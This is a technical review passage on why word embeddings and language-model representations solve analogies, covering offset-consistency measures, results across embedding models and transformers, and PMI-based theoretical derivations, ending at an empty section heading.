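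In the exact parallelogram from earlier, with *king* at (4,1) and *queen* at (4,3), the score is the sum of a within-pair similarity of 19, an offset similarity of 4 and a remaining part of 2. Even though the offsets are identical, about three quarters of the score comes from *king* and *queen* being close together. If *queen* moves to (5,2), the offset similarity drops to 2, but the within-pair similarity rises to 22, so the cosine barely falls.

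Fournier and colleagues calculated these parts for the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, averaging over all the analogies in each of forty relations. The within-pair similarity was large in every relation. The offset similarity was always positive but smaller in almost every relation. This difference explains why Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy depends so heavily on the distance between b and b*.

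### Why the unrestricted test returns b

The same algebra explains why the test nearly always returns b when the question words are allowed as answers. For vectors of length 1, the right answer b* scores higher than b only if

o_a·o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is the cosine distance between b and b*. The offsets have to be similar enough to compensate for this distance, but Fournier and colleagues found that on average they are not.

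Geometrically, the computed point's distance from b is the length of o_a, and its distance from b* is the length of o_b − o_a, the interaction term of the four words. Among vectors of length 1, the one with the highest cosine similarity to the computed point is also the closest to it, so b* ranks above b only when the interaction term is shorter than o_a. If the two offsets are equally long, this requires the angle between them to be less than 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5.

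Suppose, for example, that b and b* have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Then o_b also has length 1, consistent with Fournier and colleagues' finding that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. Suppose also that o_a has length 1, is perpendicular to b, and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to o_b. The computed point then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to b and 0.57 to b*, while an unrelated word would be near zero. The unrestricted test therefore returns b. When b is excluded, the test returns b*, even though the offsets are 73 degrees apart.

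The offset therefore moves b far, but to a point with no word nearby. Failing the test in this way does not prove that the offsets are unrelated. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets would be strong evidence that they are related if zero were the right baseline.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Fournier and colleagues measure how parallel a relation's offsets are by taking the mean cosine between them, which they call the offset concentration score. The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions. But a high score does not show that a model has encoded the relation, because two separate clusters of words are enough to produce a high score.

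Suppose a model places countries in one region and capitals in another, with *France* at (0,0), *China* at (0,2), *Paris* at (10,2) and *Beijing* at (10,0). The offset from *France* to *Paris* is (10,2), and from *China* to *Beijing* it is (10,−2). Their cosine is 0.92, which looks like a strong capital-of direction. Yet adding the French offset to *China* gives (10,4), which is closer to *Paris* than to *Beijing*. The wrong pairs, *France* with *Beijing* and *China* with *Paris*, have parallel offsets, both (10,0).

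The high cosine comes from the gap between the two regions. If the capitals move to (1,2) and (1,0), their arrangement is the same but the gap is a tenth as wide:

| Gap between countries and capitals | Cosine between correct offsets | Cosine between swapped offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

The useful test therefore compares correct pairs with swapped pairs from the same two groups. Fournier and colleagues base a pairing consistency score on this comparison. For a relation with 50 word pairs, they calculate the 1,225 cosines between the true offsets. They then leave the start words in place, shuffle the end words so that none keeps its true partner, and calculate the cosines again.

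The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. A score of 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 is chance. In the country and capital example, the score would be 0 because the swapped offsets are more parallel than the true ones. Fournier and colleagues average the score over 50 shuffles.

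Pairing consistency measures how reliably the correct pairing makes offsets more parallel than shuffled pairings do, but not by how much. A relation could score close to 1 with offsets that are far from parallel, as long as the shuffled offsets are even less parallel. The measure also ignores differences in length, so it tests for a consistent direction but not for additivity.

### The word2vec results

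Fournier and colleagues ran both measures on BATS, the set that Rogers and colleagues used for their analogy tests. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, had built it because the older sets covered few kinds of relation and covered them unevenly. In the Google set, for instance, two versions of the capital–country relation make up 57% of the semantic questions. The forty relations are divided equally among four types:

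| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inflection | *student*–*students*, *strong*–*stronger*, *follow*–*followed* |
| Derivation | *life*–*lifeless*, *create*–*recreate*, *argue*–*argument* |
| Encyclopedic | *Athens*–*Greece*, *Bolivia*–*Spanish*, *dog*–*bark*, *actor*–*actress* |
| Lexicographic | *cat*–*feline*, *car*–*engine*, *sofa*–*couch*, *up*–*down* |

For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues removed words that a dictionary database lists under more than one part of speech, then took the fifty most frequent pairs that remained. The Google set includes words such as *walk* and *walks*, which can be nouns or verbs, and this ambiguity makes any direction the relation has harder to detect. Gladkova and colleagues could not filter the semantic relations as strictly, because common nouns such as *dog* can also be verbs, and excluding them would leave mostly rare words.

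Fournier and colleagues compared the true pairs with several artificial sets. In one set, they shuffled the partners within each relation. In others, they paired the start words of one relation with the end words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, or replaced the start words with random words.

| Measure and word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
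|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| Concentration, true pairs | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Concentration, partners shuffled | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Concentration, mismatched relations of the same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Concentration, mismatched relations of different types | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| Concentration, random start words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |

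The pairing consistency of every artificial set was between .499 and .501, as expected for unrelated pairs. When both words of each pair were random, the concentration was zero.

In three of the four types, some mismatched relations have more concentrated offsets than the real ones. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched groups of words may lie further apart, like the row with the wider gap in the example. Pairing random start words with encyclopedic end words gives a concentration of .204, slightly higher than for the true pairs, so one coherent group of words is enough to make the offsets look somewhat parallel.

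The offsets of encyclopedic relations have a concentration of .198, but .170 remains after the partners are shuffled. Most of their apparent direction is therefore a shift from one kind of word to another, and matching each country with its own capital adds little. For inflection, shuffling lowers the concentration from .295 to .111, so most of it depends on the correct pairing.

Some of the low scores were predictable from the relations themselves. Bolivia and several other countries share Spanish as their language, so the offsets from country to language cannot all be equal. The same applies to cities and states. Synonyms and antonyms have no natural order. If the offset from *up* to *down* represented "opposite", the offset from *down* to *up* would represent it too, but it points the other way. A low score on such relations shows only that no single offset encodes them.

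The type averages also obscure differences between relations. BATS classes pairs of male and female words, such as *king* and *queen*, as encyclopedic, along with animal sounds and the colours of things. We therefore can't tell from the encyclopedic average of .559 how consistent the gender offsets are.

### How far the offsets are from parallel

Even for inflection, a mean cosine of .295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) describe the directions in the earlier result as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those of unmatched pairs.

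For two equally long offsets with a cosine of .295, the interaction term is about 1.2 times as long as each offset. It would be zero if they pointed in the same direction. As a simplification, each offset can be modeled as a shared part plus a part specific to the word pair, with the specific parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. Under this model, a mean cosine of .295 means that the shared part accounts for about 30% of an offset's squared length.

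Averaging offsets, as Mikolov and colleagues did, emphasizes the component they share, and Fournier and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. For a relation with fifty pairs and a concentration of .295, the mean cosine between an offset and the average direction is about .56, nearly twice the mean cosine between two individual offsets. Some of the increase occurs because each offset contributes to the average. Even if fifty offsets were mutually perpendicular, each would have a cosine of .14 with their average. A diagram or statistic based on the average direction therefore exaggerates how well the offsets agree.

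Fournier and colleagues conclude that the analogy test is flawed and that researchers should replace it with pairing consistency. They also conclude that word embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. The evidence for such regularities is strong for inflection, reasonable for derivation, and weak for the two semantic types. A pairing consistency of .539 means that a cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from shuffled pairs in 54% of comparisons, which is hard to describe as a regular transformation of meaning.

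### Other embeddings, including those of GPT-2 and BERT

Fournier and colleagues ran the same measurements on five other sets of embeddings. GloVe, like word2vec, learns only from text. Dict2vec and Numberbatch also use external knowledge, which Numberbatch takes from ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge. The last two sets are the fixed vectors that the transformers BERT and GPT-2 assign to tokens before any layer processes the context.

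| Embeddings | 3CosAdd accuracy, inflection | Consistency, inflection | Consistency, derivation | Consistency, encyclopedic | Consistency, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .686 | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .645 | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| dict2vec | .503 | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .360 | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| BERT tokens | .568 | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
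| GPT-2 tokens | .119 | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

Numberbatch has the most consistent offsets for every type of relation, but it ranks fifth of six on the analogy test for inflection. Someone choosing embeddings by analogy score would therefore reject the set with the clearest linguistic directions. Numberbatch's lead doesn't show that text alone produces such directions, because part of its information comes from the graph.

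The two measures can also rank relations differently within one set of embeddings. GloVe's accuracy is .281 on encyclopedic analogies and .167 on derivational ones, but its pairing consistency is higher for derivation (.710 against .623). Fournier and colleagues attribute the higher encyclopedic accuracy to clusters of words. Gladkova and colleagues had been surprised that derivation was so hard, with only three of its ten relations reaching 20% accuracy, but part of the difficulty evidently came from the analogy test.

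BERT's token vectors are nearly as consistent as word2vec's on inflection, so the pattern is not limited to models designed to produce word embeddings. GPT-2's vectors are unusual in being more consistent on derivation than on inflection, and they are close to chance on both semantic types. Since these vectors are only the input to the first layer, the low scores don't rule out more regular offsets in later hidden states.

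### Subspaces of hidden states

Hidden states have to encode much more than a word's meaning. A language model may also need the word's spelling, capitalisation and grammatical form, and these could obscure a regular difference in meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether analogies in the open model Llama-2-7b work better once much of the irrelevant information is removed.

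Feucht and colleagues used two kinds of attention head identified in earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, while token induction heads copy its exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state and passes on. They added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads and multiplied hidden states by the sum, which they call a concept lens. They built a token lens the same way from the token induction heads. Neither lens was trained on analogies.

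To get a vector for a word, they gave the model a short phrase such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. They then computed *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest word. With the concept lens, accuracy reached 80%, versus 47% for the raw hidden states. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five examples.

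The token lens worked better for changes of spelling, such as *code* to *coding*. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms ending in *-s* worked only with the token lens, perhaps because they have more to do with agreement than with meaning. Feucht and colleagues also tried summing the matrices of all attention heads instead of only selected ones. The better of the two lenses beat this sum on most of the 14 tasks from the Google set, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. The gain therefore depends on which heads they select.

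A lens is a matrix, and multiplying four vectors by a matrix also multiplies their interaction term by it. A lens can therefore shrink an interaction term, but it can't create one where the original vectors were additive. If the arithmetic works better after the concept lens, a plausible reason is that much of the interaction term lay in directions the lens suppresses. Feucht and colleagues found that they could keep only the strongest 256 of the lens's 4,096 directions without losing accuracy.

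Suppressing directions can also make offsets parallel trivially. A lens that kept only the difference between countries and capitals would make every offset parallel, but it would also put all the capitals in one place, so the test could not distinguish *Beijing* from other capitals. The high accuracy rules out this extreme case.

Feucht and colleagues' result does not establish how consistent the offsets are, because they measured retrieval rather than angles and did not run a control with shuffled pairs. Without that control, their result does not distinguish a capital-of direction from a general shift towards the capitals that leaves *China* nearest to *Beijing*. The candidate answers were only the words in each task, far fewer than the vocabularies used in older tests. Their test was stricter in one respect, because the question words remained possible answers. Many of the errors were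 question words, the same failure that Linzen found in word2vec.

### Analogies in small transformers

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, tracked the geometry as a model learned. They invented 20 entities in two groups of ten. The same labelled relations connect the members within each group, so each entity has a counterpart in the other group. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on facts about these relations and on examples of counterparts. A special token, f, marks the step from an entity to its counterpart.

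The test measured whether the transformer could name an entity's counterpart when training had not included that fact. The transformer first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations, and only later succeeded at analogies. Holding out a tenth of the counterpart facts gives a very small test when each group has ten entities, but the ability to solve analogies also appeared in worlds with 100 entities.

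Minegishi and colleagues tracked two geometric quantities. The first was the Dirichlet energy, here the sum of squared distances between counterparts, which fell substantially before the model began to solve analogies. The second was the cosine between the vector for f and the displacement from the source entity's vector to the vector that the model's output layer assigns to its counterpart. This cosine rose as the model began to solve analogies. Their explanation is that attention brings the source entity's vector to the position of f, where the model adds the two vectors and gets a vector close to the counterpart's.

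The Dirichlet energy measures within-pair similarity, which also confounds the analogy test. It would be lowest if counterparts had identical vectors and therefore no offset. Minegishi and colleagues point out that it also changes when the vectors grow longer. The cosine with f is better evidence of parallel offsets, because displacements that all point along f must be roughly parallel.

But if f mainly leads from one group to the other, the displacements of mismatched pairs might also point along f. Minegishi and colleagues did not compare matched with shuffled pairs. They did replace some of the second group's relations with random ones, and the analogies became less accurate as the proportion of random relations increased. This shows that accurate analogies depend on matching relations in the training data, but not that the correct pairing makes the offsets more parallel.

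In one run, the model learned to solve analogies and then lost the ability with further training. The Dirichlet energy rose again as the probability of the right answer fell, which further supports a link between geometry and ability. But Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational and that stronger causal tests are needed.

They also looked for the pattern in pre-trained models. They gave Google's open Gemma 2 models prompts that described two small groups with matching relations and asked for a counterpart. The distances between counterparts shrank in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. Llama models showed the same trend. The smaller Gemma model gave the right answer a probability of 74% with the main prompt, but it gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one when the prompt used the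 notation of the artificial task. The evidence for these pre-trained models consists of distances and two-dimensional projections, which Schluter had criticised as a guide to parallel offsets. Neither shows whether the offsets between counterparts point in the same direction.

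## Mathematical derivations of analogies from word statistics

Word2vec learns from pairs of words that occur near each other in text, and no step of its training compares four words at once or optimizes for parallel offsets. Yet for some relations the offsets are more parallel than expected by chance. Several groups have tried to derive this from the statistics of text. They all begin by treating an embedding as a compressed table of word counts, but they disagree about which property of the table makes the offsets parallel.

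### Embeddings as a compressed table

word2vec trains two vectors for each word: a word vector w for the word itself, and a context vector c for the word as a neighbour of others. Training raises the dot product w·c for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random, with k random pairs for every real one. In a second paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that the best possible values are

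w_i · c_j = PMI(i,j) − log k

where PMI, the pointwise mutual information, is

PMI(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i,j) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j, and P(i) is the frequency of word i. If two words each make up a thousandth of a text, they would form one pair in a million by chance. If they form four in a million, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. GloVe instead fits log P(i,j) minus an adjustable constant for each word. Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that this is a more general form of the same equation, since the constants can absorb the word frequencies.

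Each word's row in the PMI table lists its PMI with every word in the vocabulary. If four rows have an interaction term of zero, their embeddings under any linear compression of the table do too. The constant log k cancels. But word2vec's compression is only roughly linear. Fournier and Dunbar found a mean correlation of 0.64 between word2vec vectors and a linear compression of the PMI table from the same text, over the ten thousand most common words.

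A table for 10,000 words has 100 million entries, far more than vectors of 200 entries each can reproduce, so it has to be compressed. The standard method splits a symmetric table into a sum of simple patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word and has a weight, its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The method keeps the 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's embedding is its number in each of them, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

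Applied to the plain PMI table, this method works badly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, tried it on two billion words of Wikipedia and got 8.4% on the Google analogy set, against 68.0% for word2vec. PMI goes to minus infinity as a pair becomes rarer, so the compression spends most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur together. By simplifying word2vec's training objective, they derived a different table, with entries

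(P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

This quantity is close to PMI when a word pair occurs about as often as chance predicts, but it stays between −2 and 2. Compressing it gives a score of 66.3%, nearly as high as word2vec's. Derivations that start from exact PMI therefore describe an idealised version of word2vec.

### Probability ratios and random walks

The oldest explanation goes back to Pennington, Socher and Manning, who introduced GloVe in 2014. They argued that ratios of probabilities reveal what distinguishes two words. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, turned this into a condition for analogies. *King* is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman* if, for every word x in the vocabulary,

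P(x | king) / P(x | queen) ≈ P(x | man) / P(x | woman)

where P(x | king) is the probability of finding x near *king*. If *beard* is five times as common near *king* as near *queen*, it should also be five times as common near *man* as near *woman*.

PMI(x, king) is log P(x | king) − log P(x), so if we take logarithms of both sides of the ratio condition and subtract, every P(x) cancels and the PMI rows of the four words have an interaction term of zero. The ratio condition is thus additivity expressed as a property of text, and the explanation is only as good as the reasons for expecting text to have that property. Ethayarajh and colleagues' main theorem also requires embeddings that reproduce the table without error, although they argue that analogies still hold with some noise.

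Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst also show that the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as PMI(x,y) + log P(x,y) increases. Allen and Hospedales object that equal distances don't guarantee parallel offsets. For example, a square of paper folded along its diagonal still has four equal sides, but its opposite sides are no longer parallel. The four word vectors must also lie in one plane, which Fournier and Dunbar consider unlikely because real offsets are far from parallel.

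In 2016, Arora and colleagues started instead from a model of text as the product of a random walk through a space of meanings, in which words that lie close together occur together more often. If the word vectors fill this space evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors equals their PMI, and departures from the ratio condition stay small.

The weak point in Arora and colleagues' derivation is the assumption that word vectors fill the space evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the PMI table would then have a set of identical eigenvalues, one for each dimension. In real PMI tables, the eigenvalues vary widely and the leading eigenvectors correspond to recognisable differences in meaning. Arora and colleagues also assumed that a word's two vectors are the same. Allen and Hospedales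 point out that this would require a PMI table without negative eigenvalues, which typical text does not produce.

### Paraphrase

Allen and Hospedales start from meaning instead of geometry. In their terms, *king* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words found near *king* have the same distribution as the words found where *man* and *royal* both occur. For an analogy, they compare two pairs, {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*}, and derive

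PMI row of *queen* = row of *king* − row of *man* + row of *woman* + paraphrase error + dependence errors

The paraphrase error is a list with one entry for each context word. Each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of that word's probability near one pair to its probability near the other. The dependence errors measure how far the two words in each pair are from occurring independently, and are unrelated to whether the four words form an analogy.

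This equation holds for any four words, including *king*, *spoon*, *Tuesday* and *yellow*, if all the probabilities are defined and above zero. It therefore explains analogies only through the added claim that the errors are small when the words form an analogy. Allen and Hospedales did not need Arora's assumption of an evenly filled space. Their result also applies directly to the rows of the PMI table, which explains why Levy and Goldberg succeeded with plain count vectors.

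Fournier and Dunbar tried to measure the paraphrase errors. They trained word2vec on a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, using a context window of five words, and looked up the word pairs implied by the BATS analogies, such as *king* and *woman*. Only 16% of these pairs appeared in the same window, so the paraphrase error could not be measured for the other 84%.

Where they could calculate the paraphrase error, it was large. For each word pair, they ranked the 100 million possible pairs of common words by how well each paraphrased it. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the true counterpart should rank near the top, but in 25 of 30 relations its median rank was between one million and seven million. That is within the closest 7% of pairs, but an analogy has to single out one word. The dependence errors were even larger, with average lengths of 514 to 1,302 across the relations,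 compared with 97 to 432 for the paraphrase errors.

Allen and Hospedales had anticipated the problem of missing pairs and assumed a corpus and window large enough for every probability to be above zero. A small sample cannot refute a claim about the true probabilities. However, Fournier and Dunbar's word2vec vectors came from the same small sample and short window and still reached the usual scores on BATS, so those analogies did not depend on *king* often appearing next to *woman* in the sample. The equation is mathematically valid, but the evidence that small paraphrase errors produce real analogies is poor.

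### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues give a reason why text might satisfy the ratio condition. They describe each word by a list of attributes, such as royal or not, female or male, and plural or singular, each with a value of −1 or +1. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, one at each corner of a d-dimensional cube, and the simplest version of the model assumes that all of them exist. The idea of words as corners of a cube comes from Rumelhart and Abrahamson.

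The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Write M(i,j) for the ratio P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)), so that PMI is log M. In the symmetric case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, an attribute of strength s multiplies M by 1 + s if the two words share its value and by 1 − s if they do not. The strength lies between 0 and 1. M is the product of these factors over all attributes:

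M(i,j) = (1 ± s_1) × (1 ± s_2) × … × (1 ± s_d)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

log M(i,j) = log(1 ± s_1) + log(1 ± s_2) + … + log(1 ± s_d)

Changing one attribute of word i changes one term of this sum by an amount that does not depend on the word's other attributes. The PMI rows are therefore exactly additive, and the ratio condition also holds exactly. Both results still hold when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, although the factors are then more complicated.

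Two attributes are enough to check this by hand. Let a be +1 for royal words and −1 for common ones, let b be +1 for female and −1 for male, and give both attributes a strength of 0.5. With a' and b' for the attributes of the neighbouring word,

M = (1 + 0.5·a·a')(1 + 0.5·b·b') = 1 + 0.5·a·a' + 0.5·b·b' + 0.25·a·b·a'·b'

Two words that share both attributes have M = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so they occur together a little more than twice as often as chance predicts. Words that share one attribute have 0.75, and words that share neither have 0.25:

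| | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *woman* | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *king* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| *queen* | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The interaction term of the rows, *man* − *woman* − *king* + *queen*, is (1, −1, −1, 1), so the rows of M are not additive. The first three parts of M cancel, but the product term 0.25·a·b·a'·b' contributes ±0.25 four times in each column, always with the same sign, for a total of 1 or −1.

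The logarithms of the three values are 0.81, −0.29 and −1.39. The first column of the interaction term is then 0.81 + 0.29 + 0.29 − 1.39 = 0, and the other three columns are also zero. They are exactly zero because 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.75 × 0.75. With the bounded substitute for PMI that Karkada and colleagues derived, the interaction term is close to zero, at ±0.14 on these numbers.

### Why the raw ratios can also give analogies

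The logarithm is not strictly necessary. Embeddings built from M itself can solve analogies too, provided that they have few dimensions. In the example above, M has four eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 1. Scaled by the square roots of these, they give each word four coordinates:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Sex | Royalty × sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
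| *woman* | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| *king* | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.5 |
| *queen* | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The first three coordinates are additive, and the whole interaction term is in the fourth. A three-dimensional embedding drops the fourth coordinate because it has the smallest eigenvalue, so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

With all four coordinates, the analogy fails because *king* − *man* + *woman* is (1, 0.71, 0.71, −1.5), which is at a distance of 2 from *queen* but only 1.73 from *king* and from *woman*. It also fails with too few coordinates. If royalty were slightly stronger than sex, a two-coordinate embedding would keep only the constant and royalty, so *king* and *queen* would have the same vector.

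The same pattern holds for any number of attributes. The eigenvalue of a single attribute is proportional to its strength s, and that of a product of two attributes is proportional to s_1·s_2, which is smaller than either strength because strengths are below 1. If all strengths are similar and small, every single attribute has a larger eigenvalue than any product, so a compression that keeps the largest eigenvalues and stops before the products is nearly additive.

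Unequal strengths can prevent this. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two attributes has weight 0.72 and enters the embedding long before the third attribute, so no cut-off keeps all the attributes and excludes all the products. Log M has no product terms, so in the model it gives perfect accuracy once the embedding has about as many dimensions as there are attributes, however unequal their strengths.

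### Tests on Wikipedia and in simulation

Korchinski and colleagues tested the predictions on Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and the Google question set. They counted an answer as correct if the right word had the nearest vector in the vocabulary. Analogies appeared at low embedding dimensions, and analogies in different question categories appeared at different dimensions, which is consistent with attributes of unequal strength. On average, embeddings of log M were more accurate than embeddings of M, and the accuracy of the log M embeddings levelled off.

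This result is compatible with the 8.4% that Karkada and colleagues got from plain PMI, because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, so no entry could fall below about −4.6. Both results fit the view that logarithms help as long as the rarest pairs don't dominate.

They tested noise only in the model, not on Wikipedia. They multiplied every entry of the table by a random factor, and accuracy with log M could remain excellent even when a typical entry was wrong by a factor of nearly three. This is because an attribute affects every entry in the table, whereas random errors largely cancel. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, each attribute has an eigenvalue of about 141 in log M, while noise of this size produces eigenvalues of at most about 32. Adding an attribute doubles the attribute eigenvalues but multiplies the largest noise eigenvalue by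 only 1.4. Accuracy eventually falls at high embedding dimensions because the extra eigenvectors contain only noise.

The model also doesn't need every combination of attributes to exist as a word. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the 4,096 words, which removed more than 97% of the table's entries. Analogies among the remaining words still worked, even with some noise.

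These simulations assume that errors in different entries are unrelated, but real departures from the model are often related. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies, both of which would systematically distort many entries. If text followed the noiseless model, offsets would be exactly parallel, but Fournier and colleagues measured a mean cosine of only about 0.3 even for inflection. The Wikipedia tests measure retrieval, not angles, so they do not show how much of this gap comes from noise and how much from real interaction between attributes.

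### Removing the analogy's own word pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether embeddings learn a relation, such as the one between *king* and *queen*, from sentences that contain both words. For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained one of its word pairs from a three-billion-word collection of web text, then trained word2vec again from scratch.

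Deleting sentences also makes the words themselves rarer. In a second version, Chiang and colleagues therefore replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. A stricter version removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, so that *king* never appeared with *queen*, *man*, *woman* or any other family word in the test. In all, they trained 184 models. These are the accuracies on the semantic part of the Google set:

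| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed | Any two removed, sentences replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Family | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
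| Average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 42.7% |

Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for nationalities but not for world capitals, where removing the pairs reduces accuracy by more than a third. A plausible reason is that "female" is an attribute of thousands of words, while the link between a capital and its country depends more on sentences that name both. Average accuracy on the semantic relations of BATS fell from 18.3% to between 13.3% and 16.4%.

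The attribute model predicts that most of the accuracy will remain. With eight attributes, each of the 256 words has exactly one partner that differs from it only in sex. Resetting those pairs to chance level changes 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. The other entries still record that *king* occurs near male words and *queen* near female ones, and they determine the eigenvector for sex almost as precisely as before. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on their Wikipedia table by resetting the entries for matching pairs instead of deleting sentences, and accuracy barely changed.

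Chiang and colleagues applied the exclusion rule, so part of the surviving accuracy probably reflects words that are merely near neighbours. Their experiment still rules out the idea that embeddings need examples of a relation to solve analogies about it. It also fits badly with the paraphrase account, because the stricter deletion removes every sentence in which *king* and *woman* occur together, and the probabilities in the paraphrase error come from such sentences.

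### How the directions form during training

The derivations so far concern finished embeddings, but Karkada, Simon and colleagues also worked out how embeddings develop during training. In their simplified version of word2vec, with small random starting values, the model learns the eigenvectors of the table one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The time needed to learn each one is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as choosing a smaller embedding dimension, because both keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and leave out the rest. On Wikipedia, the first three eigenvectors correspond to the broad topics of people's names, government and geography.

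Karkada and colleagues took the offsets of about 30 word pairs for each relation, such as verb tense. They call these offsets "task vectors", which is another use of the term. They found that each offset is mostly a combination of a handful of the leading eigenvectors, so no single eigenvector represents the relation. For verb tense, many of these eigenvectors have to do with history or change over time.

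They then compared the offsets within a relation and found one strong shared direction, while the remaining variation looked like random noise. This agrees with the angles that Fournier and colleagues measured. As the embedding gains dimensions, it first captures more of the shared direction, but later dimensions add mostly noise and lower the signal-to-noise ratio. Relations with a higher peak ratio also had higher analogy scores.

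Accuracy can hold steady even as this ratio falls and the parallelogram gets worse. Adding dimensions moves *Japan* + (*Paris* − *France*) further from *Tokyo*, but it also spreads out all the other words, so *Tokyo* remains the nearest word. The levelling-off that Korchinski and colleagues observed at high dimensions therefore does not prove that the offsets stay parallel there.

### Circles in word vectors and language models

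Two-valued attributes can describe sex or grammatical number but not the time of year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended the theory to continuous attributes. They found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them, so *March* and *May* occur together about as often as *August* and *October*. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. The two with the largest eigenvalues are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting the months on these two coordinates gives a circle.

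When the months are evenly spaced on a circle, each month-to-month offset is rotated 30 degrees from the one before it, so the offset from January to February points in the opposite direction from the offset from July to August. No single offset therefore represents the relation "next month", even though that relation is highly regular in text.

The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues reset every entry for a pair of months to chance level in a table of 25,000 words. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months around it in the right order. (The researchers left out *May* because of its other meanings.) Words like *ski* and *beach* occur more in some seasons than others, and a table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. Using number words instead of the seasonal words did not recover it.

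The same shapes appear in a language model. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the hidden states of the last token. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve like the one the theory predicts from word counts. Some features of the hidden states had other causes. Gemma 2 processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar vectors. For the American states, the top eigenvector separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from one-token names.

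### What the text supplies and what the learner supplies

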